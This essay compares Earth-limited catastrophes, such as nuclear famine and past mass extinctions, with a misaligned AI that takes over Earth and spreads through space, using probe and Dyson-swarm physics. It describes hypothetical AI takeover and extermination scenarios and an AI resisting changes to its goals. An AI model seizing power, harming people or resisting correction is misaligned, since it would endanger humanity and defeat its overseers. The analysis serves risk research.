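# Misaligned AI that spreads beyond Earth, compared with catastrophes limited to Earth

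## Catastrophes limited to Earth and outcomes that spread beyond it

Most disasters that could threaten humanity would be limited to Earth. A nuclear war might kill billions of people and end a civilisation, but it would leave other planets, stars and galaxies unchanged. So would a pandemic or an asteroid impact. But an artificial intelligence (AI) that took control of Earth and kept gathering material and energy might send machines to other planets and then to other stars. The effects of the catastrophe could still be growing long after humans were extinct.

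Some researchers put misaligned AI in a separate category from other dangers to humanity because it could spread beyond Earth. Whether it belongs there depends on whether such a system would expand at all, and on what would happen to life on Earth and anywhere else it reached.

The online essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* divides threats in the same way. Events such as nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts drastically change a planet's atmosphere but don't spread into space, so a human settlement on another world could survive them. A distant settlement offers much less protection against dangers that can travel between star systems.

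Dangers other than AI could also spread beyond Earth. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) mentioned a speculation that a particle accelerator might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, creating a bubble of destruction that would expand through the galaxy and beyond at the speed of light. He added that this seems impossible according to the best current physics. Such a bubble would destroy everything it reached, whereas machines under an AI's control could take some things and leave others. The fate of a forest, or of microbes on a distant moon, would therefore depend on what the AI was trying to do.

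### Four outcomes

People who compare AI with other catastrophes usually have one of four outcomes in mind. Two of the four involve an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power on Earth against human wishes.

| Outcome | Direct victims | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster that humanity survives | People alive at the time, and many animals | Recovery, and whatever a recovered humanity goes on to do, on Earth or in space |
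| Human extinction with no successor | Everyone alive at the time | Other species go on evolving, and space stays open to any later civilisation |
| An AI takeover that stays on Earth | All humans, whether dead or merely powerless, and other species as far as the machines displace them | On Earth, what the AI permits; elsewhere, everything that was possible before |
| An AI takeover followed by expansion beyond Earth | The same, plus any life on the worlds the machines reach | What the AI's goals leave room for, and whatever lies out of its reach |

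A disaster that humanity survives can still be enormous. Bostrom calls such a risk "endurable", because people can recover from the damage or find ways of coping with it. His examples include a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and a world war fought with conventional weapons. But he also warned that a collapsed civilisation might never return to its former level, because humanity may already have used up too much of the easily reachable coal, oil and minerals. Humans would then survive but lose most of their prospects. A permanent collapse would affect the rest of the universe much as extinction would, since nothing leaves Earth in either case.

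Extinction "with no successor" means that no machine or other intelligence takes humanity's place when the last people die. The clearest example would be a disease that killed only humans. Wild animals and plants would survive, many with more room than before. Something else could also settle space later. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, an essay from the effective altruism movement (which looks for the most effective ways of doing good), names as candidates another animal species that develops a civilisation, extraterrestrials, and an uncontrolled AI that humans had built. If the AI did so, it would be a successor, and the extinction would no longer fit this definition.

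An AI could take over without killing anyone. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence (AGI), distinguishes between takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe, which are often confused. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Extinction is narrower, because humanity could also lose its future by falling permanently under another power. Takeover is in one way broader, because an AI in charge could in theory leave humans with better prospects than they had before, though few people who worry about takeover expect it to go that well.

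An AI takeover that is limited to Earth may not stay that way. An AI that has remained on Earth for a century could still send machines into space in the next, so the limit depends on the AI continuing to have reasons to stay. A war, by contrast, ends, and its survivors can assess the damage.

Expansion beyond Earth means a lasting spread of machines that take matter and energy from other planets, stars or galaxies. A single research probe sent past Neptune would not count. Nobody knows whether there is life beyond Earth that the machines could harm. Even if there is none, they would occupy places where life might later have begun or another civilisation might have settled. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, noted that a latecomer may be unable to colonise once competitors have secured the resources within reach. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, considered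 the reverse case in a thought experiment where an AI of alien origin threatens Earth.

How far an AI spreads does not determine how much harm it does. One system could fill a galaxy with machines while avoiding every inhabited planet, and another could kill everything on Earth without ever leaving it.

### Intelligence and goals

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) described two ways one could be built. A well-meaning team could make a mistake in designing its goals, or the builders could deliberately make it serve only themselves, in which case its goals would match what they want but not what humanity would want.

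The worry about misalignment centers on superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, because a weak system with bad goals can do only limited harm. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence explicitly includes scientific creativity and social skills. It excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which achieve things no individual could but are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect.

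The same paper contains the field's best-known example, the paperclip maximiser. A design error gives a superintelligence the top goal of making as many paperclips as possible, so it starts turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Making paperclips is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Getting metal, energy and factories are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it make paperclips. Stopping anyone from changing its final goal is also an instrumental goal, because a machine with a new goal would make fewer paperclips.

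The paperclip maximiser is indifferent to people, whales and alien microbes, meaning that its goals give them no weight, for or against. It would use their atoms for the same reason it would use a rock's. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more generally that a superintelligence with strange goals is a threat because of its indifference, and that it needs no wish to hurt anyone.

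The example makes a large assumption, that the AI's goal can never be completed. No quantity of metal is enough to make "as many as possible," so the AI always has a reason to keep expanding into space. An AI with a more modest goal would need some other reason to leave Earth.

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom formulated it in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Many people's first reaction is that a machine intelligent enough to conquer the solar system would be too intelligent to care about paperclips, but under the thesis it could still have the goal of making them. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and the philosophers Müller and Cannon explain the name with a graph that has intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Each possible agent is a point on the graph, and according to the thesis, no region of the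 graph is ruled out.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He leaves open whether there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. Even if there are, and even if real intelligence requires understanding them, a machine could lack that ability and still plan far better than people do.

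The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, as Bostrom says in a footnote. It does not estimate how likely a real AI is to have bad goals. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, attributes some of the confusion on this point to the name. Readers can easily take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" and then conclude that an AI with acceptable goals is extremely unlikely. That much stronger claim needs evidence about how people build AI systems.

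*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that an intelligent system could in principle have any goal, but argues that AI systems which compete and improve themselves will not end up with arbitrary ones. It contends that competition would favour systems that value intelligence itself, keeping their options open and learning more about the world. If that is right, the paperclip maximiser is a poor guide to the goals a real system would have. However, the essay offers no guarantee that the goals competition favours would be compatible with human life.

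### How machines from Earth could spread

The discussion of expansion refers throughout to two technologies that nobody has built, self-replicating probes and Dyson swarms. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds, so one successful launch could eventually put machines around a great many stars. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, whom Naudé credits with proposing such craft. A Dyson swarm is a large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. It would give an AI seeking energy a reason to visit a star even if the star had no useful planets.

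The reachable universe is the part of space that something leaving Earth now could ever get to. It has a limit because the expansion of space is speeding up. Bostrom pictured an AI's machines filling a rough sphere around their home planet that grows at some fraction of the speed of light. Growth stops when the remaining galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to catch, so some of the universe would be out of reach of even the most expansive takeover.

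### Where the comparison came from

The comparison in its present form dates from the first decade of this century, though speculation about machines that take over is older. Naudé traces the term "existential risk" to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which sorted risks by how many people they affect, how badly, and how likely they are. Existential risks affect all of humanity and leave it unable to recover. In Bostrom's words, the outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper listed both nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence as existential risks. Its superintelligence example already extended beyond Earth, with a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

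The following year, Bostrom (2003) gave a reason in *Astronomical Waste* to think that the stakes were on the scale of galaxies. The energy of stars is going unused, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support an immense number of good lives. He argued that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should care much more about ensuring that humanity eventually settles space than about doing so sooner.

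Neither paper explained why an AI with some arbitrary goal would want so much. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) offered an explanation in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. One is the drive to acquire resources. In a 2008 presentation, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he listed the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that a system has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. The idea that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, is now called instrumental convergence. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, presents it as a claim about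 most possible goals, with exceptions. Bostrom's 2012 paper then combined resource-seeking with self-replicating probes to arrive at the expanding sphere of machines.

The early papers leave a gap in the comparison. Bostrom's definition of existential risk measures a catastrophe by what becomes of intelligent life from Earth. An AI that outlived humanity would itself be intelligent and from Earth, so this case has to count as existential because of lost potential rather than extinction. But on that measure human extinction and an expanding AI come out much the same, because humanity loses the chance to settle space either way. If the expanding AI is worse, the difference has to lie with the other species on Earth, any life on other worlds, civilisations that might have come later, and whatever the machines themselves create. How much worse it is for Earth's other species depends in part on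 how much of the living world would survive a nuclear war or a pandemic.

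## Disaster models and Earth's history: what an Earth-limited catastrophe leaves behind

### Famine after a nuclear war

A large nuclear war would kill most of its victims through hunger. Bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas start firestorms, which send soot high into the atmosphere. Sunlight heats the soot, which rises further, spreads around the world and dims the sun for years. Crops then fail in countries that no bomb has hit. Scientists first warned of this "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

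In 2022, climate and food researchers published famine estimates for six possible wars. They simulated each war's effect on the climate, then fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into models of four staple crops and of ocean fisheries. They then calculated how many people each country could feed at the end of the second year, when its stores would be gone, assuming that international food trade had stopped. Four of the six wars illustrate the range of results.

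| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The three smaller wars are between India and Pakistan, and the largest is between Russia and the United States with its allies. In the largest war, the air over farmland cools by up to 14.8°C within two years. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now during the last ice age. Harvests of the main crops fall by about 90%, and the cold lasts more than a decade.

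The countries in the model had 6.7 billion people in 2010, the year of the food data. Even the worst war therefore leaves food for about 1.4 billion, roughly the world's population in 1870. Australia does best, because its wheat harvest shrinks only a little or grows, and New Zealand also suffers less than most. The researchers expected both to receive refugees from hungrier countries.

How many people starve depends on what the survivors do as well as on the amount of soot. After the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and shared it equally across the world. The researchers doubted that people would share so equally. They left out some things that would help, such as greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that grow with little light. They also left out shortages of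 fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light, which would make matters worse.

Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that experts still disagree about the climate effects. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, identifies major uncertainties at each stage of the modelling and recommends that government agencies support projects to compare the models. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies also wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the whole range of possible outcomes. The figure of five billion deaths is therefore best read as the result of one severe scenario, for which the researchers had only one climate simulation.

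None of the six wars comes close to sterilising the planet. In the oceans, growth of the tiny plants that feed other sea life falls by 3% in the smallest war and 37% in the largest. The model provides little information about wild land animals, and the best evidence on them comes from a much larger disaster.

### What a mass extinction left alive

About 66 million years ago, an asteroid struck Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. The impact wiped out about 76% of species, including pterosaurs, ammonites, most marine reptiles and all dinosaurs except birds, according to *The Mesozoic terminated in boreal spring*. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* concludes that soot was probably the main cause of the extinctions, with sulfate possibly contributing. If so, the asteroid killed largely in the same way a nuclear winter would.

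Life returned quickly even to the Chicxulub crater, the point of impact. Scientists who drilled into the 200-kilometre crater found burrows and other traces of life in the first sediments laid down after the impact. *Life before impact in the Chicxulub area* recounts that the crater became habitable within a few years. New species took longer to appear, with some new plankton emerging within 2,000 years, according to the University of Texas Institute for Geophysics' *Evidence of lightning fast evolution found after dino killing asteroid impact*. Biodiversity continued to recover for 10 million years.

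Plants fared better than animals in the long run. *The end-Cretaceous plant extinction* estimates that most regions in the Americas with good fossil evidence lost more than half of their plant species, yet no major group of land plants disappeared worldwide. Flowering plants came to dominate the world's forests, and the rainforests of the American tropics date from this period.

An even worse extinction, 252 million years ago, killed perhaps 90% of marine species. In the interview *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences*, Douglas Erwin and Shuzhong Shen discuss a rich community of fish, molluscs and arthropods that lived in southern China only a million years later. Scientists used to think that life took about 5 million years to begin a real recovery. On land, Guo, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid riparian ecosystem recovery in low-latitudinal North China* that riverside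 ecosystems were back after about 2 million years.

Life as a whole has been very hard to kill, but the groups that died out never returned. Forests and reefs recovered after the asteroid impact, while ammonites were gone permanently. Human extinction would probably follow the same pattern and be permanent, even as wildlife recovered.

Only a planet where life survived can have anyone on it to study fossils, so Earth's fossil record would show a series of recoveries even if disasters of this size usually sterilised planets. The record is therefore better evidence about how life recovers than about how often it does.

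### How long Earth stays habitable

Ten million years is short compared with the time life on Earth has left. The slowly brightening Sun limits that time. As Earth warms, rainwater should react faster with rocks and remove more carbon dioxide from the air. That offsets some of the warming but could eventually starve plants of carbon dioxide. If warming speeds up this reaction only slightly, plants will last longer and die of heat instead.

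Estimates of how long the biosphere will last have grown. James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield put the time remaining at about 100 million years in 1982, and a widely used 1992 estimate raised it to 900 million. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, used newer data suggesting that rock weathering responds only weakly to temperature, and concluded that land plants could last for 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and put the maximum between 1.35 and 1.87 billion. Some of that range depends on plants such as cacti surviving on extremely little carbon dioxide, which nobody has tested properly. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) adds chemical reactions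 on the ocean floor and random changes in volcanic activity, and still finds that at least a billion years is likely.

Large animals may die out before plants do, because they need oxygen. *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (2021) estimates that oxygen will stay above 1% of its present level for about 1.08 billion years, give or take 140 million. Humans need far more than 1%. The highest settlements on Earth suggest that people can live permanently with 53 to 59% of today's oxygen (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*). However, the oxygen estimate assumes that plants will run short of carbon dioxide, which the newer work on rocks calls into question. A billion years is a reasonable round figure for how long complex life has left, a hundred times as long as the recovery from the asteroid.

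### Whether intelligence would evolve again

If humans died out, complex cells, sexual reproduction and animals with large brains would still exist, so evolution would not have to start over. But the last stage, in which some animal develops language and technology, would have to happen again. As far as anyone knows, it has happened only once on Earth, so it is hard to estimate the odds.

The "hard steps" model uses the timing of that single case to infer how rare intelligence is. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared after a large part of the Sun's life had passed. The speed of evolution has no obvious connection to how fast a star ages. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, humans should have appeared early. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the rare planets that do will tend to produce it late, because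 several unlikely things have to happen before time runs out. Humans did appear late, so Carter concluded that intelligence is rare.

A hard step, in this model, is an evolutionary change that humans could not have existed without and that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose a planet gets through all of its hard steps in time. On average, the steps will then be evenly spaced, and the gap between the last step and the end of habitability will be about as long as the gaps between steps. This gives a simple formula:

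number of hard steps ≈ time taken to reach intelligence ÷ time remaining

Intelligent life took about 4.4 billion years to emerge on Earth. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the formula gives four or five hard steps. Graham and colleagues' longest estimate of the time left, 1.86 billion years, gives 2.4. Intelligence could still be rare with fewer hard steps, because even one step could be extremely unlikely.

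Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate how unlikely four evolutionary steps are. In one version, they dated the origin of life to 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells to 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction to 1.2 billion, and intelligence with language to the present. They assumed that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years.

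They began by assuming almost nothing about how long each step takes on average, giving the same probability to each power of ten between a few minutes and ten billion billion years. Then they updated those probabilities using the dates, and corrected for the fact that nobody would be here to do the calculation if any step had failed to happen in time.

The probability that a planet like Earth had a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence was 18% before the dates were used and 0.03% afterwards. With only two steps, the origin of life and the emergence of intelligence, it was about 3%.

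The dates rule out very fast steps but not very slow ones. An average wait of a trillion years fits the fossils about as well as one of a billion trillion, because in either case observers exist only on planets where the steps happened unusually early. The most extreme results therefore depend on the longest average wait that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed at the start. In a three-step version, they found that they would have had to cap the average wait at about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. They considered such a low cap unreasonable, but someone who thinks these changes build up gradually, without needing a freak accident, might accept it.

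Their result is about a planet starting with no life at all, so it is too pessimistic as an answer to what would happen after human extinction. Only the last step would need repeating. If that step happens at a constant rate, with an average wait of *w* years and *T* years remaining, its chance of happening again is

1 − e^(−*T*/*w*)

With a billion years left, the chance is 63% if the average wait is a billion years, but only 1% if it is 100 billion years. We can't distinguish these two cases with any confidence from the fossil record.

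Mills and colleagues dispute that there were any hard steps. They argue that something that seems to have happened only once in the history of life may not be improbable. It may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no trace. Or the first species to evolve it may have taken over the available space and kept others from doing the same. They mention an amoeba that acquired its own photosynthetic machinery around 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants. Biologists had long thought that kind of event was unique. If the amoeba had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

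Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans by the state of the planet. Oxygen didn't reach levels that people could live with until about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have existed for the first 91% of Earth's history, however quickly evolution worked. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried a version of their model in which oxygen rose late. It made fast steps look more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability still went to chances below one in a trillion. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, only to have a testable alternative.

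Crows use tools and octopuses solve problems, and Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have driven other intelligent relatives to extinction, possibly including the Neanderthals. If humans are what keeps a second technological species from appearing, human extinction would remove that obstacle, and there would still be plenty of oxygen. But a lot could also depend on luck. Mammals owe much of their later success to where the asteroid landed. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* estimates that it had only about a 13% chance of causing a mass extinction, because the rocks in most places it could have hit contained too little soot-forming material.

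If a catastrophe limited to Earth wiped out humanity, another intelligent species might eventually replace it, but this is not assured. A successor would probably take millions of years to evolve and would have no particular reason to share human values. A civilisation from elsewhere might also settle the space that humans had left unused.

### An AI catastrophe without a lasting successor

A misaligned AI could cause a disaster that ends in much the same way. Suppose an AI helped to release a deadly engineered virus while it still depended on people to run power stations, repair data centres and make computer chips. If everyone died, the electricity would fail and the AI would stop working soon afterwards. Earth would be left with its wildlife, ruins and perhaps a billion years in which something else could evolve. The effect on the rest of the universe would be the same as if a natural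 disease had killed everyone.

An AI that planned well and cared about the distant future would have a strong reason not to cause a catastrophe of this kind before robots could replace the people it relied on. So such a catastrophe is more likely to come from an AI that made a mistake, that wanted only something it could finish quickly, or that was following the orders of people who wanted mass death. In these cases, the AI need not be a superintelligence.

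If some people survived, they might recover, as they might after a nuclear war. They would know that powerful AI was possible, and they would probably still have some machines and written knowledge. They might learn from the disaster or repeat it. If they repeated it, the second AI catastrophe might spread beyond Earth even though the first had not.

An AI might instead be able to maintain itself but have no goals beyond Earth. It might aim only to run one set of factories forever, or to keep control of the planet. The harm would then stay on Earth, but the AI would remain as a successor, so past recoveries would be a poor guide to what came next. After the asteroid, the sky cleared and the survivors spread into the empty habitats. Machines that kept using the land, water and sunlight would leave survivors fewer places to spread into, possibly for as long as Earth stayed habitable.

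The nuclear models have a similar weakness as a guide to AI. In those models, Australia survives because its wheat can still grow, and the soot can't adapt to kill the survivors. An AI that wanted no survivors could attack Australia next, destroy stored food, or wait for people to leave their shelters. Researchers can estimate how many people a cold decade would kill, but they have never observed a global disaster caused by an intelligent opponent.

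Humanity is the closest example on record of a disaster whose cause persists. The direct effects of the end-Cretaceous asteroid ended quickly, but people are still clearing land and driving species to extinction. *The end-Cretaceous plant extinction* warns that the eventual loss of plant species could match the loss after the asteroid.

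## Physical estimates: how far and how fast machines from Earth could spread

Voyager 1, the most distant human spacecraft, has been flying for nearly 50 years, but Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is almost 1,600 times as far away. In *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, the astronomer Bailer-Jones (2026) calculates that a probe would have to travel at 8.5% of the speed of light, about 1,500 times faster than Voyager 1, to get there in 50 years. No existing engine can propel a probe to anywhere near that speed.

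An AI that had taken control of Earth would start with the spacecraft humans already have. The most detailed estimate of what it could do from there is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Armstrong and Sandberg studied why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and used humanity as an example of a civilisation that decides to spread, but the physics would be the same for an AI. They concluded that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to send machines towards every galaxy within reach.

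### Designing machines that nobody can build yet

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering. They look for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build, without explaining how to build them. They make two large assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything nature already does. For example, an acorn grows into an oak that makes more acorns, so machines that copy themselves should be possible. The second is that machines can take over any task a person can perform, which would make even dismantling a planet a matter of time and energy.

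This kind of reasoning has sometimes worked. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and a full list might look much worse. It also found that almost nobody has worked out how hard Dyson swarms or self-replicating probes would be to develop, even with advanced AI. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures are therefore better evidence of what such machines could do than of when anyone could build them.

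### The probe

The most important part of the probe is the replicator, which lands on an asteroid or planet and makes copies of itself and anything else it needs. Armstrong and Sandberg gave it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and its arms. Acorns also replicate, and the smallest weigh about a gram, but they have soil, water and air to work with, while an asteroid offers mostly rock. The instructions would take up little room, since a gram of DNA can hold nearly 10²¹ bits. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit was 500 tonnes, based on a cautious 1980 design that would need 500 years to copy itself. That is 17 million times their preferred figure, so the 30 grams is little more than a guess.

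A launcher near the Sun would give the probe its speed. It might be a coilgun, which pushes objects along with magnetic fields. The probe would need no fuel to set off, but it would need fuel to stop. The relativistic rocket equation shows how much:

Δ*v* = *c* tanh[(*u*/*c*) ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)]

Here Δ*v* is the speed the probe has to lose, *c* is the speed of light, *u* is the speed of the exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the masses before and after braking. The engine has to slow down its own unburned fuel as well as the replicator, so the fuel needed rises steeply once the probe is travelling much faster than its exhaust. With a fission engine whose exhaust speed is 4% of light speed, stopping a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light requires a probe of about 31 tonnes, a million times the replicator's mass.

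Armstrong and Sandberg considered three engines, rounding the masses up. Their launch times assume that a Dyson swarm supplies all the power.

| Engine for braking | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Time to launch all probes | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
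| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

A 35-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light has about as much energy as humanity uses in a year. The Sun gives off that much in about a millionth of a second.

Some probes would be lost to dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a probe could survive impacts up to that size, and that it could fold up so tightly that only one square centimetre faced forwards. The number of probes to launch, so that one can be expected to arrive, is

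*R* = e^(*dAρ*)

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the area facing forwards and *ρ* is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies at 99% of light speed, this gives about 31 probes, which they rounded up to 40 for each galaxy. At the lower speeds they allowed two.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg proposed powering the launches by turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would provide nearly 4 kilograms per square metre, enough for a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

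The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Machines would use the power to mine rock and throw it into space, where factories would turn it into more solar collectors. Those collectors would beam energy back to Mercury, and the mining would speed up. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that:

- a third of the sunlight that fell on the collectors would reach Mercury as usable energy;
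- a tenth of that energy would go into lifting material off the planet, with the rest used for processing or lost;
- half of the material would be suitable for collectors;
- it would take five years to turn rock into working collectors in the right orbit.

A rough calculation shows why the swarm grows so quickly. At Mercury's distance, each square metre receives about 9 kilowatts of sunlight, and lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about 9 megajoules. One square kilometre of collectors could lift about 33 kilograms a second. In five years it would lift 5 million tonnes, and the usable half would make about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. If the swarm grows 670-fold every five years, it can surround the Sun in six rounds, or 30 years.

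Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller calculation gave 31 years and 85 days. Most of the planet's mass would be removed in the last four years, because the swarm would be small until then.

Heat is a serious problem for this schedule. In the blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman calculates that if the Sun's entire output were sent to Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would reach about 97,000°C. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 3,700°C, so machines would have to work more slowly to let the planet cool. By the same method, dismantling Mercury would take roughly 50 years at that melting point and 14,000 years at a more manageable 700°C. Thinner collectors would help because they would require less material from the planet. Mining asteroids would also help because they are spread out and lose heat more easily, but the whole asteroid belt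 has less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

A swarm that captured only a thousandth of the Sun's output could still launch all the fusion probes, in 250 days instead of six hours. A complete swarm would block Earth's sunlight, whatever its builders intended for the planet.

### How many galaxies are within reach

The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, a small cluster of galaxies held together by gravity. Galaxies outside the group are moving away as space expands, and this expansion keeps adding to the distance a probe must travel to reach one. Beyond a certain boundary, not even light could reach them.

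Astronomers call this boundary the event horizon. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, explains that an event horizon exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates. Most of the galaxies in photographs such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. We see them as they were long ago, but nothing leaving Earth now will ever reach them.

The philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the boundary at 16.5 billion light-years, measured by how far away galaxies are today. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside it, less than 5% of those we can observe. The distance a probe can travel is

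distance = ∫ *v* / *a*(*t*) d*t*

where *v* is its speed and *a*(*t*) is the scale of the universe at time *t* compared with now. As *a*(*t*) grows, each year of flight covers less of the distance on today's map, so the total approaches a limit even if the flight never ends. A probe that kept up half the speed of light would get half as far as light. It would have an eighth as many galaxies to choose from, because volume depends on the cube of distance.

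Maintaining a constant speed is difficult, however. The expansion of space reduces a coasting probe's momentum, so the probe gradually slows down relative to the galaxies around it. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast all the way, while Ord also considers probes that stop at galaxies along the way and speed up again.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Farthest distance when coasting (light-years) | Galaxies reached when coasting (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Galaxies reached at constant speed (from Ord's figures) |
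|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion | 1.16 × 10⁸ (116 million) | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 7.62 × 10⁸ (762 million) | 10 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 4.13 × 10⁹ (4.13 billion) | 19 billion |

The last two columns also differ because they use different estimates of the number of galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg used an estimate from *A Map of the Universe* of 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe, while Ord used a newer estimate that implies 400 billion galaxies of all kinds.

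All these figures depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, staying roughly as it is. If it weakened enough to stop the acceleration, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a probe could reach.

### What a delay would cost

Ord calculates that about three galaxies become unreachable each year, a loss of one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume.

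| Delay before leaving | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

Delays matter much less than speed. If dismantling Mercury took 14,000 years instead of 31, about 42,000 of 20 billion galaxies would move out of reach. But at a top speed of 10% of light speed, only a thousandth of the otherwise reachable matter would be in range. An AI trying to acquire as much matter as possible would do better to spend a million years improving its engines than to leave at once with slow ones.

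Galaxies are moving out of reach slowly. If a catastrophe limited to Earth wiped out humans and another technological species took 100 million years to evolve, 98% of the galaxies now within reach would still be available to it.

### Earth compared with everything within reach

Starlight gives a simple way to compare the resources of a planet, a star, a galaxy and the reachable universe. The power figures come from Ord.

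| Source | Power (watts) | Compared with Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ |

The last ratio is 4 × 10⁴⁶ divided by 2 × 10¹⁷, or 2 × 10²⁹. It's an upper limit for starlight, because it assumes travel at the speed of light and ignores stars that burn out before the machines arrive. At a constant 10% of light speed, the ratio falls to 2 × 10²⁶.

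Even if every intergalactic probe failed, the Milky Way alone would provide 2 × 10²⁰ times the sunlight Earth receives. These numbers measure available energy, not harm, and using the light of a lifeless star might hurt nobody.

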